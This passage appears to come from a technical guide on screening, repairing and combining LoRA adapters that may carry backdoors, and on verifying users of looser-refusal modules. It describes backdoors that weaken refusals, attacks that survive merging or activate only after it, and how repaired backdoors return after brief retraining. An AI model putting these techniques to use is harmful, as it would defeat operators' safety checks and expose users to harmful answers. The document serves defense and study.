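Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if malicious adapters are rare. Suppose a hub screens 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are malicious, with a test that catches 85% of malicious adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how common malicious adapters are. The expected results are:

| | Malicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|
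| Flagged | 8.5 | 99.9 |
| Passed | 1.5 | 9,890.1 |

The test flags about 108 adapters, of which 8 or 9 are malicious. In general, if a share $\pi$ of adapters is malicious, and the test catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, the probability that a flagged adapter is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here, a flagged adapter has a 7.8% chance of being malicious, or about one in 13. That is 78 times the original rate of one in 1,000, so a flag is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify accusing the maker. Among the adapters that pass, about one in 6,600 is malicious.

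A test on 50 clean adapters can't establish that a detector is good enough to screen thousands, even if it produces no false positives. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had none among 50 clean adapters for each base model, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, the hub would have about 580 false alarms instead of 100.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, running it on the 108 flagged adapters would leave about eight, seven of them malicious. But the two tests together would miss nearly three malicious adapters instead of one or two. Real tests are rarely independent. In Lelle's study at 1.5 billion parameters, the behavioral and weight scores had a correlation of 0.74, so the second test would probably help less than this.

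If an operator has only 20 adapters, a test with a 1% false positive rate has about a one in five chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them, and somebody could examine any flagged adapter by hand. The operator can reasonably reject anything that either test flags, whereas a hub that did so might remove a lot of harmless work.

### What repair can do

A repair tries to remove a backdoor while keeping the adapter's useful skills. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, propose one that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in a model's activations. The defender runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model, with and without the suspect adapter, and measures this direction each time. When the model is in use, the patch then changes the activations $h$ in each of the last eight layers to

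$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha_b b + \alpha_o o$$

where $b$ is the base model's refusal direction, $o$ is a correction for the way the adapter has moved it, and the two constants set the strength. In effect, the patch pushes the model back toward the base model's habit of refusing.

Huo and colleagues tested it on adapters for school mathematics problems. Each had one of five backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests. They compared it with three older repairs: further training on clean data, pruning (removing some of the weights), and CROW, which uses clean data to make the model's layers behave more consistently. The table shows the average attack success rate over the five backdoors:

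| Base model | No repair | Further training | Pruning | CROW | LoRA-Patch | Task accuracy, before and after LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 74.6% | 39.0% | 72.3%, 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 40.2% | 70.6%, 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 50.1% | 59.7%, 57.4% |

LoRA-Patch lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 points and took about 15 seconds to prepare on Llama 3. The older repairs barely helped, and in five of the nine cases the attack became slightly more successful.

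LoRA-Patch is clearly the best of the four, but it leaves backdoors working 39% to 50% of the time, which is not safe in a public service. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A stronger setting lowered the success rate of one backdoor on Llama 3 from 22.2% to 10.1%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 66.3%.

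The main results used 200 mathematics questions as the harmless prompts, to match the adapter's task. Surprisingly, with general instructions instead, the average success rate on Llama 3 fell to 22.8%, and accuracy was slightly higher than before. The figures in the table may therefore understate how well the method works.

LoRA-Patch was less effective on adapters for common-sense questions, where it lowered average attack success from 73.5% to 42.0% on Llama 3, but only from 75.4% to 60.4% on Llama 3.1 and from 78.6% to 71.1% on Mistral. It was also less effective on adapters trained with the defense in mind. On Llama 3, it removed only 21.5% of the attack's success for these adapters, compared with 55.6% normally, and their backdoors still worked 53% to 67% of the time after the repair.

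The method is also a poor match for the toxicologists' module, which is meant to reduce refusals, because LoRA-Patch would counteract that change as if it were damage. This effect would be useful for a module that is supposed to leave refusals alone, such as one for writing style. Huo and colleagues tested only backdoors that affect refusal, so there is no evidence that the patch would stop a medical adapter from recommending an attacker's preferred drug.

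The patch is a separate file that leaves the adapter's weights unchanged, so the serving software has to load it every time it loads the adapter. If the patch is missing, the backdoor returns at full strength, so the operator needs a check that stops the service in that case.

Other repairs edit the adapter itself. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested a repair that removes from each matrix the direction that reacts most strongly when a phrase is added to the input. On a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered attack success from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds. The defender didn't need to know the trigger, because harmless polite phrases revealed almost the same direction.

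But the backdoor was easy to restore. Fu and Gao briefly trained repaired adapters on a few poisoned examples and measured the attack's success rate after each pass through the data. With most repairs, including LoRA-Patch, it returned to between 92% and 100% after one pass. A clean base model with no adapter was still at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two. The repaired adapters had evidently kept part of the backdoor, which is unsurprising for LoRA-Patch because it never changes the weights.

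Fu and Gao's improved repair kept the attack's success rate at zero after one pass and limited it to 43% after two in their larger test. They ran these experiments mainly on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor came back only because somebody trained the adapter on bad examples, so it can't return in a file that nobody changes. An operator who keeps a repaired adapter should therefore not train it further, especially on conversations with users.

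### When to repair, retrain or reject

When a test flags an adapter, the operator should first check whether the result is a false alarm. The operator can try more phrases, compare the file's hash with the maker's, or train a clean adapter for the same task and see whether it scores similarly. If investigating would take longer than replacing the adapter, replacement makes more sense.

Rejection is the right choice for any outside adapter that loosens refusals and that the operator can't clear. The possible harm is serious, the available repair works against the module's purpose, and a replacement may be quick to train, since Tan and colleagues trained theirs in minutes. Rejection is also right when the operator has found an adapter's trigger, because that confirms the backdoor and the adapter's maker may have planted others.

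Retraining is best when the operator has suitable data and knows where it came from. It should start with the original base model and a new adapter, because further training of the suspect adapter on clean data barely helped in Huo and colleagues' experiments. Somebody also has to review the data, because the same poisoned examples would probably recreate the backdoor. Retraining also suits an adapter that weakens refusals in a neighboring domain.

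Repair is reasonable as a temporary measure when the adapter doesn't loosen refusals, its training data is unavailable, and stopping the service would do real harm. For example, a hospital might rely on an adapter that summarizes patient records and need a few weeks to train a replacement. It could limit access to its staff, check that the patch has loaded, and put a separate filter on the model's answers. It would then have to repeat the task, refusal and probe tests with the patch in place.

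The operator should store the test results with the hashes of the adapter, the base model and any patch. If any of these changes, the old results no longer apply, and the operator has to retest the adapter before returning it to service.

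## Combining adapters and merging models

A test of one adapter shows how the base model behaves with only that adapter. Many users need more than one. A hospital toxicologist may want the chemistry company's looser module, a second module for medical terminology and a third for the hospital's report format. Even if the company has tested each module separately, nobody has tested the combination the toxicologist will use.

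### How operators combine modules

The most direct way is to load several adapters and let each one add its correction while the model processes a request. For one weight matrix and an input $x$, the output is

$$y = W_0x + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta W_i\,x, \qquad \Delta W_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{r_i}B_iA_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of adapter $i$. As with a single adapter, the operator can also add the changes to $W_0$ in advance. Apart from rounding, both versions give the same answers, so keeping the files separate doesn't stop the adapters from interfering with each other. A server that holds a hundred adapters but applies just one to each request doesn't combine them at all.

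Tan and colleagues add their permission modules this way and rely on training to keep each module's effect close to zero outside its own domain.

Merging whole models follows the same principle. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of a shared starting model and $\theta_i$ for a version trained on one task, the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Researchers call the difference $\theta_i - \theta_0$ a task vector. With $n$ models and every $\lambda_i$ equal to $1/n$, merging gives a plain average of the models' weights. The models need a common starting point because otherwise the weight in a given position may do something different in each model.

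Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, alter the modules' weight changes before adding them. TIES discards the smallest changes, determines whether the rest mostly push each weight up or down, and averages only those that push in that direction. If three modules change one weight by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.3, TIES raises it by 0.4, and the third module has no effect on that weight. If the third module was meant to make the model refuse something, losing many such changes could weaken the refusal. DARE drops a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, so two DARE merges of the same files can differ unless the operator uses the same random seed.

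### Why safety does not add up

Suppose the base model refuses a certain request and will go on refusing as long as its total loss of caution stays below 1.0. Each of two modules costs it 0.6. With either module alone the model still refuses, so both pass the test. With both at full strength the loss is 1.2, and the model answers. In general, it refuses only if

$$\sum_i \lambda_i c_i < 1$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of module $i$.

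This can happen by accident if two honest suppliers, unaware of each other, each sell the company a module that weakens refusal by 0.6. A test that records only whether the model refused won't reveal the problem, because it gives the same result for a module that weakens refusal by 0.6 as for one that weakens it by 0.1. The company would learn more by also recording how likely the model was to begin each reply with a refusal.

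Testing every pair of modules isn't always enough. Three modules that each cause a loss of 0.4 are safe in any pair, with a loss of 0.8, but unsafe all together, with a loss of 1.2. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* that scores for pairs can't rule out this kind of conflict.

Running the original two modules at half strength reduces the total loss to 0.6, and the model refuses again. But each module may have only half of its intended effect.

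### Interference between honest modules

Real losses don't follow such a simple rule. Aharon and colleagues merged four sound adapters into Llama 3.1 8B one after another and measured its score on school mathematics problems each time:

| Adapters in the merge | Full strength | Half strength | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Coding | 68.5% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Coding, mathematics | 65.1% | 70.7% | 71.3% |
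| Coding, mathematics, general language | 62.9% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| All four, including medical | 61.5% | 70.1% | 71.9% |

At full strength, every added adapter made the model worse. At half strength and with TIES, the mathematics score stayed close to the original. This is only limited evidence in favor of these methods, because none of the four adapters clearly improved that score by itself, so weakening them all could not remove much improvement. On a coding test, the score fell from 62.8% to 56.1% at half strength, 54.3% with TIES and 44.5% at full strength.

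The separate effects of the four adapters on the mathematics score add up to a loss of 10.6 points, close to the 9.2-point loss from the full-strength merge. On a Mistral model, the separate effects of two adapters add up to a loss of 10.4 points, but merging them caused a loss of only 5.1. An operator who tested each adapter separately could have predicted the first merge's loss but not the second's.

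Those experiments didn't measure safety. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, both trained for safety purposes. One graded how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, and the other refused jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. The refusing model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 9,000 for each.

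| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Correct grades, equal data | Jailbreaks refused, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the grades right, so every merge destroyed the grading skill. A company that tested only refusals after the first merge would have found no problem. TIES kept the mathematics score close to the original in the tests by Aharon and colleagues, but here the model merged with TIES got only 0.6% of the grades right. An operator therefore can't choose a merge method by its score on one task.

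The refusing model's weight changes were four to five times larger than the other model's in every layer, so they dominated the merge. The two sets of changes didn't cancel each other, since they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Where they did conflict on a weight, TIES chose the refusing model's direction 73.5% of the time. Training both models on equal amounts of data narrowed the size gap but didn't preserve the grading skill. It also made the choice of merging method much more important. From the same two models, TIES produced one that refused 69.2% of jailbreaks, and DARE with TIES produced one that refused 29.2%.

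This result comes from a single pair of small models merged with equal weights, and ordinary merges often turn out better. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of unaltered chat models and counted harmful answers to 520 dangerous requests. Two Llama 3 models gave harmful answers 1.0% and 1.9% of the time, and their merge 3.1%. Two Llama 2 models did so 3.1% and 8.1% of the time, and their merge 1.9%.

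The outcome also depends on which models are merged. Some developers merge a chat model with its base model, the version from before instruction and safety training, to make its stated confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that scores on a toxicity test got worse as the base model's share grew. The paper argues that the merged model is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That may be true for society as a whole, but it doesn't help an operator who has promised customers the chat model's refusals.

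### Attacks through one contributor

BadMerging (2024) showed that a malicious contributor can plant a backdoor in a merged image model by supplying a single part, without controlling the merging. In *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues repeated the attack on a merge of six image classifiers. The attacker's part had nothing to do with cars, but when the trigger appeared in a picture of a car, the merged model gave the attacker's chosen answer 98.4% of the time. A related attack that uses LoRA succeeded 86.1% of the time. Merge Hijacking (2025) extended the threat to language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that simple merging may spread or even amplify security weaknesses in the parts.

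Merging a backdoored model with clean ones, which some researchers had hoped would remove backdoors by diluting them, may stop an attacker who didn't expect a merge but not one who prepared for it. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones. A simple older backdoor then worked less than 0.3% of the time. BadMerging, which is designed to survive merging, worked 27.3% of the time on one set of images and 84.0% on another. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.1 points of an all-clean merge.

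In all these attacks, the malicious part contains a backdoor that a good enough test could find before the merge. Work from 2026 shows that operators can't rely on such tests. *Colluding LoRA*, published in March, showed that adapters that look safe separately can be unsafe together. In April, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported the same problem for whole language models, using an attack called TrojanMerge. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, published in October, describes backdoors that activate only after merging and urges developers to check for them both before and after a merge.

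These are laboratory results. But they mean that even a perfect test of every part wouldn't be enough to approve the combination.

### How many combinations an operator must test

The number of ways to choose $k$ adapters from $n$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

A hub with 10,000 adapters for one base model would have 49,995,000 possible pairs and more than 166 billion possible triples. If a refusal test took ten minutes on one graphics card, testing every pair would take about 950 years of computing.

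An operator only has to test combinations of the adapters it has approved, not the whole hub. A list of 20 approved adapters has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At ten minutes each, the pairs take about 32 hours and the triples about eight days, and the tests can run in parallel on several GPUs. If its customers use only a dozen combinations, the operator can test those in two hours and block the rest.

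The number of combinations stays small only if the operator limits how many modules a request can use. Twenty adapters have 1,048,576 possible subsets, which would take about 20 years to test. If each adapter could also run at any of five strengths, the 190 possible pairs would become 4,750 combinations.

Updating a module takes less testing than starting over. When the company replaces one of its 20 modules, it has to retest only that module and the 19 pairs and 171 triples that include it. This takes about 32 hours, so an operator that updates modules every week should keep the list short.

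### Removing a backdoor from a merged model

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defense that requires no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a simple backdoor in a separate copy of the model, works out which weight changes it caused, and subtracts them from the merged model. The method assumes that different backdoors change the weights in similar ways.

The better of the defense's two versions modestly reduced BadMerging's success rate, from 27.3% to 16.6% on the first set of images and from 84.0% to 65.3% on the second. Accuracy fell by less than half a point. The defense barely worked against a stronger attack that Pawlak and colleagues developed, which still succeeded more than 99% of the time on the second set.

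Zhu and colleagues tested the subtraction method on their six-part merge and compared it with their own defense, LFPM. LFPM trains an extra set of weight changes to resist backdoor-like disturbances, then blends it into the merged model.

| Defense | BadMerging: success rate | BadMerging: ordinary accuracy | LoRA attack: success rate | LoRA attack: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
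| Subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% |

Here subtraction lowered accuracy by about 20 points, far more than in the original experiments. LFPM worked much better, lowering accuracy by four to five points. An attack that Zhu and colleagues designed specifically to defeat LFPM succeeded only 2.4% of the time. On the LoRA attack, however, an older defense called PAM had a slightly lower attack success rate than LFPM. PAM's rate was 3.1%, and its accuracy was 52.2%.

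LFPM needs suitable clean data, and Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary photographs. A bigger limitation for operators of value modules is that developers tested both defenses only on image models. Harmful answers from a language model can take countless forms, so they are harder to define and count than wrong image labels. Nobody has shown that either defense would restore a language model's refusals.

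### Merging with safety in mind

Other methods try to protect refusals during the merge itself. In 2024 Hammoud and colleagues found that one misaligned model can compromise a merge of otherwise safe ones. They proposed including safety examples when choosing how much of each model to use. When Li, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to their altered models, it gave nearly all the weight to one of the two.

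They count this as a failure because the operator wanted the skills of both models, but it might still be useful as a warning. If the method can't find a safe mixture of two models that both passed their tests, the operator has a good reason not to combine them.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers to preserve a model's safety training when someone trains it further for a task. *LED-Merging* (2025) tries to find and separate the weight changes that cause conflicts between safety and usefulness. Choudhary and colleagues suggest LED-Merging as a possible remedy for the loss they found but haven't tested it.

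A provider can also merge in a module whose only purpose is safety. In *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), the provider trains a customer's adapter under special conditions and merges a safety adapter into it. The result had a harmfulness score of 8.4 and a task accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 18.0 and 63.3% for SafeLoRA, an older method. Some general-purpose merge methods had slightly lower harmfulness scores but lost more accuracy. The approach assumes that the provider controls how the customer's adapter is trained, so it doesn't help with an adapter from a hub.

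The safety tests that researchers use are also limited. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), which studies merges by well-meaning developers, notes that some of this work uses a classifier to judge replies to fixed prompts. An attacker who gets a refusal will reword the request and try again, so a merged model can do well on the fixed prompts and still be easier to jailbreak than its parts.

Retesting after every merge requires fewer assumptions than any of these methods. It detects weakened refusals whether they came from an attack, an accident or a bad choice of settings, but only if the test requests reveal them. It fails, for example, when a backdoor's trigger is unknown and so isn't in the test requests.

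The operator can repeat the search for suspicious phrases on the merged model, but needs to recalibrate tests based on weight statistics. The sum of two rank-16 adapters can have rank 32, and Lelle's rank-16 cutoff flagged every rank-32 adapter, including clean ones.

### A procedure for approving combinations

1. **Combine only when necessary.** The hospital's report format could go in the system prompt instead of a third adapter. If a user needs two modules for different kinds of request, the server can apply one at a time.

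2. **Approve combinations as well as parts.** Keep a list of the exact sets that have passed, and make the serving software reject any other set, even if every module in it has approval.

3. **Give the limit to the whole combination.** If refusals in a neighboring domain may fall by at most five percentage points, three modules that each use up four points could together exceed the limit. Looking for modules that cost less than two points each is a sensible start, but only a test of the combination can confirm that it's acceptable.

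4. **Fix the merge settings.** Record the method, the strength of each module, the software version and any random seed, and store a hash of the merged file. Aharon and colleagues' DARE merge scored 62.2% on the mathematics test in one run and 58.0% in a later one. They attribute small differences between runs to updated test software, but DARE's randomness may also have contributed.

5. **Retest refusal and every skill that matters.** Compare the merged model with the base model and with each part alone. Include domains that none of the modules should affect, reworded versions of refused requests, and any grading or filtering job that the model performs. Look at the worst result as well as the average, since a good score in mathematics can't make up for lost refusals.

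6. **Keep the originals.** Store the base model, the separate modules and the recipe for each merge. If a supplier later withdraws a module, the company can find every combination that contains it, stop using them, and rebuild the others' skills from clean files. Trying to subtract the bad module from a merged model is less reliable, especially after TIES or DARE, because the change that went into the merge is no longer the one in the module's file.

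## Checking who may use a looser module

A module can pass every test, alone and combined with other modules, and still do harm if the system loads it for the wrong person. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the base model answered 3.6% of expert chemistry questions. With the chemistry module, it answered 92.8%. An impostor who gets the module therefore gets answers about 26 times as often, even though nobody has altered the file. Tan and colleagues' design assumes that the provider has verified its users.

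Users who are wrongly accepted as members of a group also avoid modules that tighten the rules. A 14-year-old who passes as an adult never receives the age-restriction module, however well it works.

### Three kinds of evidence

An operator can decide who may use a looser module based on what the user says in the conversation, what the system infers from the user's behavior, or a verified credential.

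| Evidence | Who can forge it | Honest users it shuts out | Data that someone must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement in the conversation | Anyone who can type | People who don't mention their role, or whose statement makes the model suspicious | The conversation |
| Behavior | Anyone who acts like a member of the group or uses a member's account | Members with unusual habits | A record of activity over time |
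| A checked credential | Someone with false documents, a stolen login or an insider's help | People without the right document, device, employer or country | Identity or employment records |

The value of any evidence $E$ depends on how much more often entitled users produce it than impostors do:

$$\frac{P(\text{entitled}\mid E)}{P(\text{impostor}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{entitled})}{P(\text{impostor})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{entitled})}{P(E\mid\text{impostor})}$$

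If toxicologists and impostors are equally likely to type "I am a toxicologist", the ratio of those two probabilities is 1, and the company learns nothing from the statement. A user's behavior is stronger evidence when impostors don't know what the system looks for, but anyone can learn to ask the questions a toxicologist would ask.

A credential can be much stronger, but each document proves only part of a user's claim. A passport shows a person's name and age but not their profession. A hospital can confirm that it employs a toxicologist of that name, but not that she is the person typing. The chemistry company needs proof of both her identity and her job, plus a login that is hard for anyone else to use, and it still doesn't know what she will do with the answers.

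### Personas given to the model and claims made by the user

Research on identity and refusal covers two situations that are easy to confuse. The prompt may tell the model to answer as a persona, such as a Muslim woman, or the user may claim to be someone in particular, such as a nurse. Only the user's claim is evidence about who is asking.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) assigned 15 personas, based on gender, race, religion and disability, to 16 open models. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate politeness and rate offensiveness. These tasks were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake.

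Refusal rates varied more by model than by persona. On the offensiveness task, they ranged from 0% for one Qwen2.5 model to 87.4% for a Llama 2 model. Averaged over models and tasks, they ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. Refusal rates also varied by task, averaging 1.4% on the sentence logic task and 14.7% on the offensiveness task.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas, though the effect was large in some models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model never refused the offensiveness task without a persona and refused 17.3% of the time with one. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less, while Gemma 2 refused more than the original Gemma. All 16 models are now old, and the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

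In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) prompted four Chinese models to imitate various personas and say something about a social group. Across more than 1.4 million replies, refusals varied with the persona's gender. Some combinations of persona and group made the language over 40 times as toxic as the model's default.

Neither experiment shows what happens when a user claims to belong to a group, but in their study of cyber defenders, Campbell and colleagues found that claims of authorization made refusal more likely. Other models may respond differently. Regardless, the operator's software should choose the module based on a verified account, and nothing the user types should change that choice.

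### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Both companies now offer looser rules to people they have verified, mostly for cybersecurity. Their programs don't all change the same part of the system.

| Program | Main evidence | What changes | Where the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's identity check | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Nothing by itself | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Identity, type of work, security controls | Fewer blocks on security work | Separate filters |
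| OpenAI's age prediction | Account activity, with a selfie or ID on appeal | Teen protections turn on or off | OpenAI doesn't specify |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, as launched | Identity and account security | Fewer blocks on security work | Separate filters |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approval of the organization, with stronger checks | Access to models that refuse less | The model itself |

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company asks some users for ID before they can use certain capabilities, and during routine checks. Anthropic accepts a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, but not a photocopy, a student card or a driver's license stored on a phone. It also uses information from other companies to check age. Claude is for adults only, and in some US states Anthropic now learns from the app store when a phone's owner is under 18,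 according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the company expanded the program from one access level to three on October 6. All three include recent versions of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first restricted to selected organizations. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply for it with a government ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

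Red Team Access covers authorized attacks that test a system's defenses. It is open only to organizations and has a limit of 75 users. An established testing firm must supply proof in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. It has a limit of 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

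Approved users get what Anthropic calls "reduced blocking classifiers", so the company is relaxing filters outside the model. The model can still refuse requests, and safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, stay in place at every level.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue access removes the separate filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red access provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI doesn't say whether that training produced an adapter or a whole new set of weights. Neither company describes its program as using adapters.

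OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters and 2.0% without, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An impostor would gain almost nothing on these requests from Blue access but could get nearly all of them completed with Red access, which supports stricter checks for Red. Blue access still matters for other work, because the filters were blocking tasks the model would otherwise have done.

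Each tier's access also depends on the model. OpenAI now offers reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol to Blue users, but only Red users can get them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check includes government ID and know-your-customer screening, the kind that banks use.

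OpenAI uses behavior to predict a ChatGPT user's age before it turns to documents. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The system also considers the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's post about the rollout, but it can overrule a date of birth the user has already given. If it predicts that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. An adult can remove the limits by verifying their age with a selfie or ID.

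The system's mistake is harder to correct when it treats a teenager as an adult than when it treats an adult as a teenager. OpenAI explains that the teenager can report the error and start an age check, but a parent can't do it for them. An adult with teen limits has a reason to complain, but a teenager may prefer to keep adult access, so counting appeals would reveal more of the adults placed in teen mode than of the teenagers placed in adult mode.

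### Stolen, shared and resold access

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview. The group first gained access on the day Anthropic announced that only selected companies would receive the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating access through a supplier's systems.

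The incident apparently didn't involve deceiving Anthropic about who was a legitimate customer. It gives the chemistry company a reason to cover suppliers, contractors and its own staff in the access rules. Someone who tests the toxicologists' module for a supplier needs a personal account with an end date, just as a customer does.

Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that Okta, which sells identity software, found criminals selling stolen logins for Claude, ChatGPT and other services with customer support and money-back guarantees. Some of these logins work without the owner's password or second factor, so a careful check at enrollment doesn't prove who is using the account a month later.

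Other sellers resell access to people who can't buy it directly. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that the think tank ChinaTalk found Claude access on sale in China for as little as 10% of the normal price. Fake registration can also happen on a large scale. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for one video service's free trial, from 251 internet addresses.

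These reports mostly describe ordinary accounts, so they don't show how often people sell verified access. But an account with looser rules should be worth more to a buyer, and the person who rents it out may have passed every check honestly. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that OpenAI's identity and professional checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### An example with 100,000 applicants

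Suppose 100,000 people apply for a looser module, and 2,000 of them are impostors. Suppose also that a check stops 95% of the impostors but turns away 3% of the honest applicants. These figures are invented because the companies' pages give no error rates for their checks.

| | Honest applicants | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| Admitted | 95,060 | 100 |
| Turned away | 2,940 | 1,900 |

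Before the check, there were 49 honest applicants for every impostor. An honest applicant is 19.4 times as likely to pass (97% divided by 5%), so there are about 951 honest applicants for every impostor among those admitted. The check has worked well, but the 100 impostors it admitted now have the module.

About 61% of the applicants the check has rejected are honest, so the operator shouldn't treat a rejection as evidence of bad intent or close the person's other accounts because of it.

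A stricter check might stop 99% of the impostors and turn away 10% of the honest applicants. It would admit 20 impostors instead of 100 but turn away 9,800 honest applicants instead of 2,940. For each additional impostor stopped, about 86 more honest applicants would lose access.

If all 1,900 rejected impostors reapply and each has a new 5% chance of approval, another 95 will get in, nearly doubling the total. The real number might be lower, because the same poor forgery would probably fail twice. Still, an appeal should require new evidence. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so when they can offer stronger evidence.

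### Limiting what 100 impostors can do

The operator can reduce the harm without knowing which users are impostors. Suppose each person who uses an impostor's account sends 20 requests a day. With no controls, each impostor shares the account with enough buyers that ten people use it for a year. The table adds one control at a time:

| Controls | Calculation | Requests that could get looser answers |
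|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 10 × 20 × 365 | 7,300,000 |
| Account binding, so that only one person uses each account | 100 × 20 × 365 | 730,000 |
| Also expiry after 30 days, with no renewal for impostors | 100 × 20 × 30 | 60,000 |
| Also monitoring that catches 10% of the remaining impostors at the end of each day | 100 × 20 × 9.58 | About 19,200 |
| Also a narrow scope that covers one in ten of their requests | 100 × 20 × 9.58 × 0.1 | About 1,900 |

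With monitoring, an impostor lasts $(1-0.9^{30})/0.1 = 9.58$ days on average. The other figures are simple assumptions, and each control has weaknesses that the table leaves out.

**Account binding.** A physical security key makes an account harder to share because its secret can't be copied to another device. OpenAI says it withdraws an individual's Daybreak approval if the account no longer has a qualifying key, and the person then has to repeat the identity check. Anthropic ties approval to a specific organization, so it doesn't carry over to an employee's personal account. Account binding can't stop an approved user from asking questions on someone else's behalf.

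Making approvals expire works best against stolen accounts and people who have changed jobs, provided that renewal requires fresh proof. An impostor with a convincing forged document may still be able to renew. The company should also set separate expiry dates for approvals and for the keys that software uses to connect. Defense Access currently requires those keys to expire within seven days, and from December 15 Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys. Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, but an approved impostor can get new ones.

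Access should cover only what the user's work requires. A toxicologist who treats poisoning, for example, doesn't need answers about making poisons. This limit works only if the module's effects stay within it, and Tan and colleagues' chemistry module also weakened refusals in biology. Some limits should apply to every user. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes the program's rules before the October expansion, approval didn't unlock uses such as writing ransomware.

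**Monitoring.** Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organizations. It can reduce or withdraw access at any time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over eight months, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. So monitoring catches some people, but these cases can't show how many it missed.

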